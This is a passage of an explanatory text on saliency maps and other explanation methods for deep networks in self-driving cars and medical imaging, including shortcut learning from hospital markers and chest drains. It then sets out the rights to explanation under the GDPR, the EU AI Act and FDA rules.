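An engineer can spend days on one frame and run the network again with part of the picture changed. In Tempe, engineers also had a readable record of each class the software assigned and each path it predicted, because Uber's software worked in separate stages. Many newer systems are "end-to-end", meaning that a single network turns camera images into a steering command or a planned path, without necessarily producing a record such as "bicycle, moving along the next lane". Saliency maps may be more useful for these systems because engineers have fewer other records to examine.

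PilotNet, an early example from the chip maker NVIDIA, is a convolutional network that takes a picture of the road and outputs a steering command. It learned from recordings of people driving, without labels for lane markings or cars. To find the pixels that mattered for steering, its developers used a method that Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues (2016) introduced in *VisualBackProp*.

VisualBackProp averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer, leaving one map per layer. It enlarges the deepest map to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two position by position, and repeats this until the result is the size of the input image. The early maps are detailed but respond to almost any edge, while the deep maps are coarse but contain more that is relevant to the output. Multiplying them keeps the places where both have high values. Suppose the edge of a cloud has a value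 of 0.9 in an early map and 0.1 in a deep one, while a lane marking has 0.8 and 0.9. The cloud ends up with 0.09 and the lane marking with 0.72. The calculation takes less computation than running the network, so it is fast enough to use while the car is moving.

The method leaves out the final layers, which turn the feature maps into a steering command. Its saliency map may therefore highlight a parked car without showing whether the car shifted the command left or right.

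Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017) tested the maps in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*. They divided each picture into the highlighted regions, slightly enlarged, and the background. Then they shifted only one of the two sideways and ran PilotNet on the altered picture. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole picture, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

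This test checks a map by changing the input, just as removing the source tag from the horse photographs did. But shifting part of a picture produces a scene that no camera would record, and PilotNet may respond oddly to it. A strong average result also doesn't guarantee that the map is right for the one frame an engineer cares about.

The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars, but also bushes along the roadside. Bushes can be a good guide to where the road ends, but a network that relies on them may fail on roads without them. An engineer who saw them highlighted would have a reason to test the network on such roads.

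In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built the saliency map into the network. Their network divides its feature maps into a grid and uses a mechanism called attention to calculate a weight for each cell, with the weights adding up to one. Cells with larger weights contribute more to the next stage, which produces the steering command. The weights can be displayed as a heat map.

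A large attention weight doesn't prove that a cell affected the steering, because later layers may make little use of it. To check, Kim and Canny grouped the highly weighted cells into patches, blanked out one patch at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. They kept only the patches that made a difference. On three datasets with about 16 hours of driving in total, adding attention did not make the steering less accurate. The filtering removed highly weighted patches that had no real influence and would have misled anyone who relied on the unfiltered map.

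Attention remains popular in driving research. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network that produces an action, a written reason and a visual map for each dashboard-camera image. The network calculates the action first, then uses that result to select the reasons. The paper's new score gives credit only when the action and reason are both correct, but a reason can match the dataset's label without having influenced the action.

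### Concepts in place of maps

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) argue that saliency maps are too limited for end-to-end driving because they show where a network's output depends on the picture but not what the network has learned to represent there. If a map highlights a traffic light, the network may have detected a red light or only a pole beside the road. They also object that a map tends to highlight only the most prominent of the several causes of a driving decision.

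They work with networks that propose several paths and score each one for collisions, obeying traffic lights, progress and other qualities. Just before the scoring, such a network summarises each path and its surroundings as a list of numbers, x. Each number usually mixes several unrelated features, so Motzkus and Bernhard train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the list as

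x ≈ Dz.

D is a dictionary of directions, with more entries than x has numbers, and z gives the amount of each entry. The autoencoder sets all but a few of the values in z to zero. Ideally, each remaining entry corresponds to one recognisable feature, or "concept". To work out what a concept means, the researchers look at the scenes in which it is strongest.

Motzkus and Bernhard then replace a concept's amount with its average across the dataset and measure how the scores change. If the traffic-light score changes a lot and the others hardly change, the concept probably contributes mainly to that score. They report that suppressing concepts associated with errors helped the driving network avoid collisions, stay on the road and obey traffic lights, without retraining it.

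A saliency map can also lead to a repair, but usually a slower one, such as collecting new pictures and retraining the network. Concepts are limited because a person still has to decide what each one means from a selection of scenes, and may confidently name something that only looks coherent. Motzkus and Bernhard still use maps, tracing each concept back to the camera image to show where it occurs.

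### A warning computed from a map

A driver has no time to read a saliency map, but software could analyze it and sound an alarm. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern of a saliency map can predict that a planned path will be bad. They studied three end-to-end networks, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, which plan a path from six camera images.

Their method cuts the images into small regions and looks for a set of regions, S, that is both sufficient and necessary for the plan. If ŷ is the path planned from the full images, the two scores are

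sufficiency = −‖ŷ(only S) − ŷ‖
necessity = ‖ŷ(everything except S) − ŷ‖.

The vertical bars stand for the distance between two paths. Sufficiency is highest, at zero, when the network plans the same path from S alone. Necessity is high when removing S changes the path a lot. The method adds the two scores with chosen weights and builds S step by step, ranking large areas first and then the smaller regions inside them. A region's brightness on the final map shows how much it added to the total.

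Yang and colleagues reasoned that a plan based on very little of the scene might be fragile, so they reduced each map to three numbers. Entropy measures how evenly the brightness is spread over all six images, and spatial variance measures how widely it is spread within each one. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the brightness is divided among the cameras, from 0 if all six have equal shares to about 0.83 if one has all of it.

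They judged the combined numbers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen plan that leads to a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The three networks averaged 0.77, and the average was the same on scenes held back from the fitting. Scores based on the number and arrangement of visible objects reached only 0.55 to 0.64, so crowded scenes do not explain the result. The combined numbers were less closely linked to the size of the error in the planned path, with a rank correlation of about 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

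No single pattern signalled danger in every network. Entropy was the best of the three measures for BridgeAD, at 0.72, but reached only 0.61 for GenAD, where spatial variance did best. An engineer would have to refit the warning for each network.

An AUROC of 0.77 is also too low for an alarm in a moving car. A score of that quality might catch 70 per cent of the bad plans while flagging 30 per cent of the good ones. If 10 plans in 1,000 were bad, the driver would get 7 justified alarms and 297 false ones. Uber had delayed its braking because it feared false alarms. The test also used recorded drives, so no car followed the plans, and a "collision" meant that a planned path overlapped with an object in the recording. The method suits engineers better, since they could use it to decide which of thousands of recorded scenes to inspect first.

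### An investigator or a court

Investigators also have time, but they depend on what the car stored and what its maker hands over. After the Williston crash, no commercially available tool could read the Tesla's data, so the NTSB relied on the company to retrieve and interpret them. A saliency map would have increased that dependence, because computing one requires the images, the exact version of the network and a decision about which output to explain. An investigator who receives only the finished map also has to trust the company's choice of method. To identify the network, an outsider would need at least the software version, which is one of the entries Tesla blacked out in the 2025 reports.

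A court has to decide whether somebody is responsible, and a saliency map may have little to do with that. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its accident reports from civil suits for damages, so a court would have to establish the facts of a case like Tempe from other evidence. It would probably want to know why Uber switched off Volvo's braking system, why Uber's own system waited a second before responding, and why only one person was supervising the car. A saliency map of the woman and her bicycle would not answer these questions, even if it were perfectly faithful.

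Saliency maps could matter more in a dispute about what a company knew. If engineers had computed maps during testing that showed a network using roadside bushes to steer, a court could ask why the company had put it on the road without further tests. The maps would be evidence of what the engineers knew as much as of how the network worked. They would be most useful if someone had saved them before the crash, whatever duty the company had to give reasons.

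## Errors in medical diagnosis and what a doctor needs to check

A doctor reading a scan usually has more time than a driver does, and can ask a colleague, order another test or call the patient back. These are chances to catch a diagnostic network's error before it harms anyone. Whether the doctor takes them depends partly on how the clinic uses the network.

### From a wrong output to a patient

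In January 2025, a public clinic in Singapore began running its chest X-rays through a commercial deep network called Lunit INSIGHT CXR. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic used the network and reports on interviews with 20 of the clinic's doctors. The network sorts each X-ray as normal or abnormal and displays a heat map beside a table of suspected findings. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, still reports on every X-ray, starting with those sorted as abnormal. If the network sorts an X-ray as normal, the clinic's doctor can look at it and send the patient home without waiting for the radiologist's report, which follows by the next day.

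If the network misses a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung and can collapse the lung), the X-ray moves down the queue, and a report that would normally take about an hour may not arrive until the next day. If the clinic's doctor misses the pneumothorax too, the patient goes home with it. The radiologist may still find it, and the clinic can then recall the patient, but an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

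To reduce such misses, the clinic lowered the network's threshold score for labelling an X-ray abnormal from 0.15 to 0.10. In a local test at the new threshold, the network flagged 93.2 per cent of the abnormal X-rays and 28.3 per cent of the normal ones. Of the X-rays it labelled normal, 91.3 per cent were normal. Between 8 May and 18 July 2025, it labelled 177 of the clinic's 587 X-rays normal. If the 91.3 per cent figure also held in daily use, about 15 of those 177 showed some abnormality, although not necessarily a dangerous one.

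The network called the other 410 X-rays abnormal. When 70 per cent of X-rays have priority, an urgent one isn't read much sooner, although many of the doctors thought reports were arriving faster. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary scans and procedures. The doctors in this clinic felt that the network flagged too many X-rays, and they often waited for the radiologist before acting on an "abnormal" result.

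A wrong output can also lead a doctor to abandon a correct reading. This is hard to detect afterwards if the patient's record contains only the final diagnosis. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, asked 46 radiologists and trainees what they would do if a model's diagnosis differed from theirs. Only three said they would not trust the model's diagnosis at all. Sixteen trainees and ten senior radiologists said they would study its explanation, so a convincing heat map for a wrong answer could lead them to the wrong diagnosis. Only trials with clinicians can measure how often that happens.

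### Documented errors and feared injuries

The best-known studies of faulty diagnostic networks document wrong outputs rather than injuries to patients. Researchers ran the networks on stored images, and the results did not affect anyone's treatment. Kuang and colleagues studied a working clinic, but they interviewed its doctors and left patients' outcomes to later research.

A regulator's incident report or a court record could be better evidence of injury, but only if someone realised the software had contributed. A patient whose X-ray the network wrongly classified as normal may return weeks later to another hospital, where the doctors see only that the disease has advanced. So a small number of reports would not prove that injuries are rare. Error rates on stored images don't show how common injuries are either, because a doctor may catch many of the errors.

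### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

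The network also scored lower on each of its two sources separately than on both combined, with 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on NIH's. The combined score was higher because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2 per cent of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs, scored 0.861.

A rough calculation shows where that figure comes from. About 92 per cent of the pneumonia X-rays in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the others came from NIH. AUROC compares random pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the pneumonia X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which happens 73 per cent of the time. In another 25 per cent of pairs, both X-rays come from the same place and the rule produces a tie,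 which counts as half, so the total is about 0.86.

To test whether networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5 per cent of the patients in every set, but they varied how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC in Indiana |
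|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. Its results on X-rays from Indiana, which it was not trained on, were best when the hospital did not predict the diagnosis at all. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its individual scores are imprecise, but the network did significantly worse there than on the training hospitals in all four sets where the hospital predicted the diagnosis.

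The outside test and these rearranged training sets exposed the fault. The heat maps that Zech and colleagues computed were for a second network, which they had trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side.

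Parts of the image other than the token could also be used to identify the hospital. The researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 cells, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. Many of those cells must lie over the lungs, so a heat map for the pneumonia network could have highlighted the lungs even if the network was responding to how the hospital had processed the image.

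### Side markers and COVID-19

Many early COVID-19 detectors had an even better shortcut, because their developers took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts because these sources were more similar.

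The network trained on each dataset did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but much worse on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one network and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Testing on outside data showed that something was wrong, and saliency maps helped to identify it. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the image, where no radiologist would look for COVID-19.

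The researchers checked the maps by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. Giving the negative X-ray the positive one's marker raised its predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. The reverse swap had less effect, lowering the positive X-ray's probability from over 99.9 per cent to about 99 per cent, so the network still classified it as positive. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size.

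Researchers trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The networks altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they often also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. The detectors reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label. This shows that the alterations included most of what the detectors used, but not how much each alteration contributed.

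DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanations should be required before clinical use, partly because testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts that exist in both places. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction the X-rays passed through the body, at almost any hospital. If hospitals everywhere X-ray sicker patients from the front more often, a network could use the direction as a shortcut and still do well when tested at another hospital.

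Saliency maps also miss some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one suspected shortcut by classifying X-rays as positive or negative. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast affect the whole image, so a map may have no suspicious spot to highlight.

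### Ink, drains and the traces of treatment

Some shortcuts come from what doctors do to their patients. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin affects a melanoma network approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 moles and similar growths. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and caused significantly more false positives. The change in scores is enough to show the fault without a heat map.

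Doctors probably mark suspicious moles with ink more often than harmless ones, which would make ink a useful clue in training pictures. The network's output is therefore not independent of the doctor's judgment. If a doctor marks a mole and then runs the network on a picture of it, the resulting probability may reflect the doctor's own suspicion.

A false alarm about a harmless mole might lead to unnecessary surgery, but shortcuts can also cause a network to miss disease. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the same NIH collection to detect 14 conditions, including pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out.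 The researchers then labelled the drains in the test set and measured performance separately for cases with and without drains.

The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure was high because 80 per cent of the pneumothoraces in the test set had already been treated with a drain. The network was worse at finding pneumothoraces in patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis. According to Zech and colleagues, such a network might miss a pneumothorax in an emergency department because nobody has treated it yet.

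A radiologist found by reviewing the network's errors, not by using a saliency map, that it was worse at detecting pneumothorax in patients without chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a program that groups pneumothorax cases by the values they produce in one of the network's last layers. In the group with many errors, 17 per cent of cases had drains, compared with 84 per cent in the group with few. The program could help a radiologist decide where to look, but it worked less well on another dataset, and someone still had to recognise what the cases had in common.

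Chest drains can also make a network seem to work better for one sex than the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a network detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the number of drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in newer models that answer questions about scans in words, finding that they can perform well on average but fail on a particular finding.

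### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk

A model based on patient records made a related mistake, which researchers found because they could read its rules. Caruana (2017) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a less accurate method produced written rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk.

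The rule correctly described the data. People with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and doctors considered them to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Suppose that 20 in 100 patients with asthma would die with ordinary care but only 5 in 100 with intensive care, while 10 in 100 other patients die with ordinary care. Since few asthma patients got ordinary care, the records would show a death rate of about 5 per cent for patients with asthma, rather than 20 per cent, and 10 per cent for everyone else.

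A model trained on those records learns the risk after treatment, but the doctors wanted to know the risk before deciding on treatment. If they had sent asthma patients home because the model predicted low risk, they would have withdrawn the care that had lowered that risk. Test accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same care. Testing at another hospital would probably not reveal it either, since doctors elsewhere also treat asthma patients as urgent cases.

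The researchers used logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted evidence, instead of the neural networks. They were reasonably concerned that the networks, which had learned from the same patients, might contain the same rule and similar ones that nobody had thought to look for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) lists further patterns in a readable model, which also rated patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease as lower risk. Caruana notes that such a model could suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under normal care, but that it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

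A saliency map might not have exposed the mistake. Applied to a patient record instead of a picture, it might have highlighted "asthma" as an important input, which would have reassured a doctor, because asthma should matter in pneumonia. The written rule showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, whereas many saliency maps don't show whether an input raises or lowers a prediction.

### Looking where the disease should be

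Medicine seemed well suited to saliency maps. Radiologists have time to study an image, and they already explain their diagnoses by pointing to parts of it. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 44 of the 46 respondents said they use important imaging features to explain a diagnosis to colleagues. Radiologists also know a lot about where diseases appear, so they can see that a map for COVID-19 should not highlight a side marker or the corner of an X-ray.

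A doctor has good reason to distrust a diagnosis if the heat map highlights a corner of the X-ray, but much less reason to trust one just because the map highlights the lungs. A chest drain usually lies in the same part of the chest as the pneumothorax it treats. Zech and colleagues used a seven-by-seven grid for their heat maps, so each cell covers about 2 per cent of the X-ray. A map that coarse might highlight the correct side of the chest without showing whether the network had detected the pneumothorax or the drain.

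A sharp saliency map in the right place doesn't show that the network interpreted the tissue correctly. A pale patch on a lung may be pneumonia, a tumour or an old scar, and the map for each diagnosis could highlight the same patch. Similarly, Rudin's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlighted much the same parts of the husky image.

The patient's history can also change what a highlighted region means. One of the Singapore doctors pointed out that the heat map highlights pneumonia even if the pneumonia has improved since the last X-ray, because the network does not compare the two images. Another found the map hard to use when it highlighted many areas at once. The doctors found it most helpful for locating a single abnormality.

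### Explaining "no disease"

When a network says that an X-ray is normal, there may be nothing for a map to highlight. Consider a simplified network that divides the X-ray into 49 regions and adds their contributions to a constant of −3. Its probability of disease is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−S)),

where S is the total. If no region contributes anything, S is −3 and the probability is about 5 per cent. The answer "no disease" then comes from the constant, which does not belong to any region.

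Suppose the X-ray contains a small tumour that the network fails to detect. The tumour's region also contributes nothing, so the map is as blank as a healthy patient's. The doctor cannot tell from the map whether the patient is healthy or the network missed a tumour.

Some methods also show evidence against a disease, so healthy lungs might appear in a second colour. This would suggest that the lungs affected the answer, but it would not show whether the network would have responded to a tumour if this patient had one, which the doctor needs to know. In the pneumothorax example, the network may wrongly answer "no" because there is no drain in the image, and a map cannot highlight something that isn't there.

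This limits how much a map can help in a clinic like the one in Singapore. Many of the doctors there found the network most useful for normal X-rays, because they could send those patients home sooner. For abnormal X-rays, where the heat map could highlight an abnormality, they often waited for the radiologist. The map was therefore least informative in the cases where doctors were most willing to act without a radiologist's report.

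A generated image, like the altered X-rays of DeGrave and colleagues, might explain a negative answer better by showing how the patient's X-ray would have to change before the network reported disease. If the main change were an added chest drain, the doctor would have good reason to distrust the negative answer.

### What radiologists ask for

Generated examples of this kind were the least popular form of explanation in the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, chosen by 33 per cent of respondents. Heat maps were considered important by 65 per cent of the trainees and 79 per cent of the senior radiologists. Even more (70 and 86 per cent) wanted the model to base its answer on relevant imaging features. A heat map can show where such a feature is, but it doesn't name or measure it.

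About 12 of the roughly 14 senior radiologists surveyed (86 per cent) also wanted the standard terms and scores that they use in their own reports, such as the BI-RADS scale for breast scans, but none of the trainees did. The survey does not explain this split, and its groups were small and drawn from hospitals linked to one university.

Forty-two of the 46 respondents called explainability necessary for trust, yet most also said that a model as good as a radiologist could have a place in their work without it. When asked how they would judge a model's output, they ranked its performance first, its confidence second and its explanation third. Seventy-eight per cent considered it crucial to test a model at other hospitals, and 74 per cent considered it crucial to test it on new patients as they arrive. They apparently want explanations in addition to this evidence.

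Their doubts were strongest about bias. Biased training data worried 86 per cent of the senior radiologists, but only half of them thought an explainable model would reveal it better, and the other half were unsure. The cases above justify that uncertainty, because maps helped to expose the side markers in the COVID-19 detectors, but the hospital shortcut and the chest drains were found in other ways.

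Ketabi and colleagues recommend testing whether explanations overlap with the regions that radiologists mark and whether they are faithful to the model. These aims conflict when the model relies on a shortcut. If a network uses side markers, for example, a faithful map should overlap little with the lungs. The researchers also suggest adjusting models to increase the overlap. This could teach a network to use better evidence, but it could also make its maps look right while the hospital's image processing still influences its answers. Developers who make this adjustment would need to test the network at another hospital and on edited images, because a better-looking map could no longer be independent evidence that the shortcut was gone.

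## Who is owed reasons: law, responsibility and the case for testing instead

Most radiologists surveyed by Ketabi and colleagues wanted explanations, but that does not oblige anyone to provide them. Whether a hospital, lender or carmaker owes reasons depends on who is asking and what they need them for.

### The applicant, the doctor and the regulator

People who want to contest a decision need to know what to dispute. Suppose a lender's program gives 40 points for a steady income and 2 for each year at the current address, and the lender requires 50. An applicant with a steady income and three recorded years at her address gets 46 points and is refused. If the lender tells her that its record shows three years and that five would have been enough, she can reply that she has lived there for six. A chart that highlighted "address", as a heat map highlights a region, would be correct but less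 useful, because it would not show the number of years on record or how far she fell below the threshold.

A patient is in a harder position because, if a heat map highlights a patch of her lung, she still needs a doctor to tell her whether the patch is diseased. The map helps her most when it highlights something clearly irrelevant, such as the left/right marker in the corner of the X-ray, because she then has grounds for a complaint before anyone has settled the medical question.

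The doctor who signs the diagnosis needs to be able to justify it. If the saliency map draws her attention to a patch of the X-ray and she sees a pneumothorax there, she can cite what she sees, and it no longer matters why the network highlighted the patch. If she sees nothing there, she learns only that the patch influenced the score, which she could hardly offer to a patient or a court as a reason for treatment. Evidence that the network is usually right about X-rays like this one would serve her better, and she already relies on that kind of evidence when she prescribes a drug.

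A regulator decides whether a system can be used on thousands of future patients, and one patient's heat map has almost no bearing on that decision. From a large collection of maps, the regulator could learn that a network often responds to side markers and decide what further test to demand, but approval would still depend on the result of that test.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Under European law, the person who contests a decision has the clearest right to reasons. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their view, contest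 the result and demand that a human step in. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, a part of the preamble that is not binding by itself, but in neither article. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that it does.

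A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The agency claimed that its method was a trade secret. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

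The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency could not meet this duty by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also could not refuse on the ground that the calculation was too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result, as in the example of the two extra years.

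This suggestion suits black boxes well because a company can change one entry, run the model again and report what happened without knowing how the model reached either answer. The report will be accurate for that change, but the company chooses which changes to report and may prefer harmless ones. The method also works better for a credit file than for an X-ray, because an applicant can correct her address, while a patient learns little from hearing that different pixels would have produced a different diagnosis.

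A saliency map could meet the Court's standard only if it showed what the network had actually used. Giving someone a plausible but unfaithful map would repeat the agency's mistake. Of the GDPR passages quoted in the judgment, Recital 58 comes closest to requiring a picture. It recommends "visualisation" where appropriate, in addition to plain language.

CK also had no way to check the agency's account. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead ruled that a company must give material that includes trade secrets or other people's data to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice therefore found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever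 a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. This approach makes sense for a deep network because a court could appoint someone to run the network on altered inputs, which few patients or borrowers could do themselves.

### When a doctor makes the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it probably does not apply when a doctor looks at the X-ray, considers the network's output and decides. In an earlier credit case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient might argue the same about a clinic whose doctors almost always follow the network. Extending the ruling from credit to diagnosis would be a considerable step, and the outcome is uncertain.

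If a hospital left a diagnosis entirely to software, the GDPR would set a stricter condition. Automated decisions may not use sensitive data, including health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

Article 15 also gives a patient in Europe the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about her, regardless of who made the decision. The Court treated CK's credit profile as data she could obtain this way. By the same reasoning, a patient could probably ask for the network's score for her X-ray, and for the heat map if the hospital had saved it. The hospital would be giving her a copy of a record, with no duty to show that the map was faithful.

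### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes with a computer's help. Its Article 86 gives the people affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the affected person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or a hospital, must provide the explanation.

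*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations of AI decisions must let people challenge those decisions effectively. The research group AlgoSoc expects the legal article granting a right to explanation to have limited practical effect, partly because it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

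It also applies to fewer systems than its title suggests. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used for credit assessment, recruitment and law enforcement. Most diagnostic imaging software is high-risk because it is a medical device under Section A of Annex I, and that does not bring it under Article 86. But Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so a network that sorts X-rays in an emergency department might fall under Article 86 when the same network in an outpatient clinic does not.

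Cars belong to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text, shows that only a handful of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 86 is not one of them. Systems that manage road traffic are in Annex III, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that Article 86 excludes safety components of that kind. A pedestrian hit by an automated car in the EU would have to seek reasons for the car's decision under other laws.

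The Act's other relevant duties protect the professional more than the affected person. Article 13, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account "for example" of the available interpretation tools, and to disregard or reverse it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A saliency map could count as an interpretation tool, but a convincing one might increase this bias.

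Because Article 14 preserves a doctor's power to override the system, she would find it hard to argue afterwards that the network made the decision, and she would have to explain why she followed its output.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the law to postpone them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

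| System | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring (Annex III) | From 2 December 2027 | Covered |
| Imaging software approved as a medical device (Annex I, Section A) | From 2 August 2028 | Not covered unless Annex III also lists its use |
| Cars (Annex I, Section B) | Only through future vehicle rules | Not covered |

Article 86 was not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, so until December 2027 a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

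Some medical software may be exempt for longer. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to medical devices where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

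### Device approval in the United States

In US law, whether some medical software is regulated depends partly on whether it provides an explanation that users can review. Software that advises health professionals is exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions, one of which is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this test in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026.

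Another condition is that the software does not analyse medical images. A network that reads chest X-rays, for example, fails this condition and remains a medical device subject to FDA review, however well a saliency map explains its output.

The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) covers software that marks suspicious areas on scans. It asks manufacturers to describe the algorithm and the data used to develop it, and to measure how well the software performs by itself. A companion guidance covers reader studies, in which doctors interpret the same scans with and without the software. Together, the two documents mostly ask for evidence of performance.

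None of these European or American rules is known to require a saliency map. A company may offer one to help meet Article 13 or 14, or to answer a request for an explanation, but it could also offer a table of error rates, a list of the factors that affected the result, or a statement of what would have changed it.

### Treatments that nobody understood

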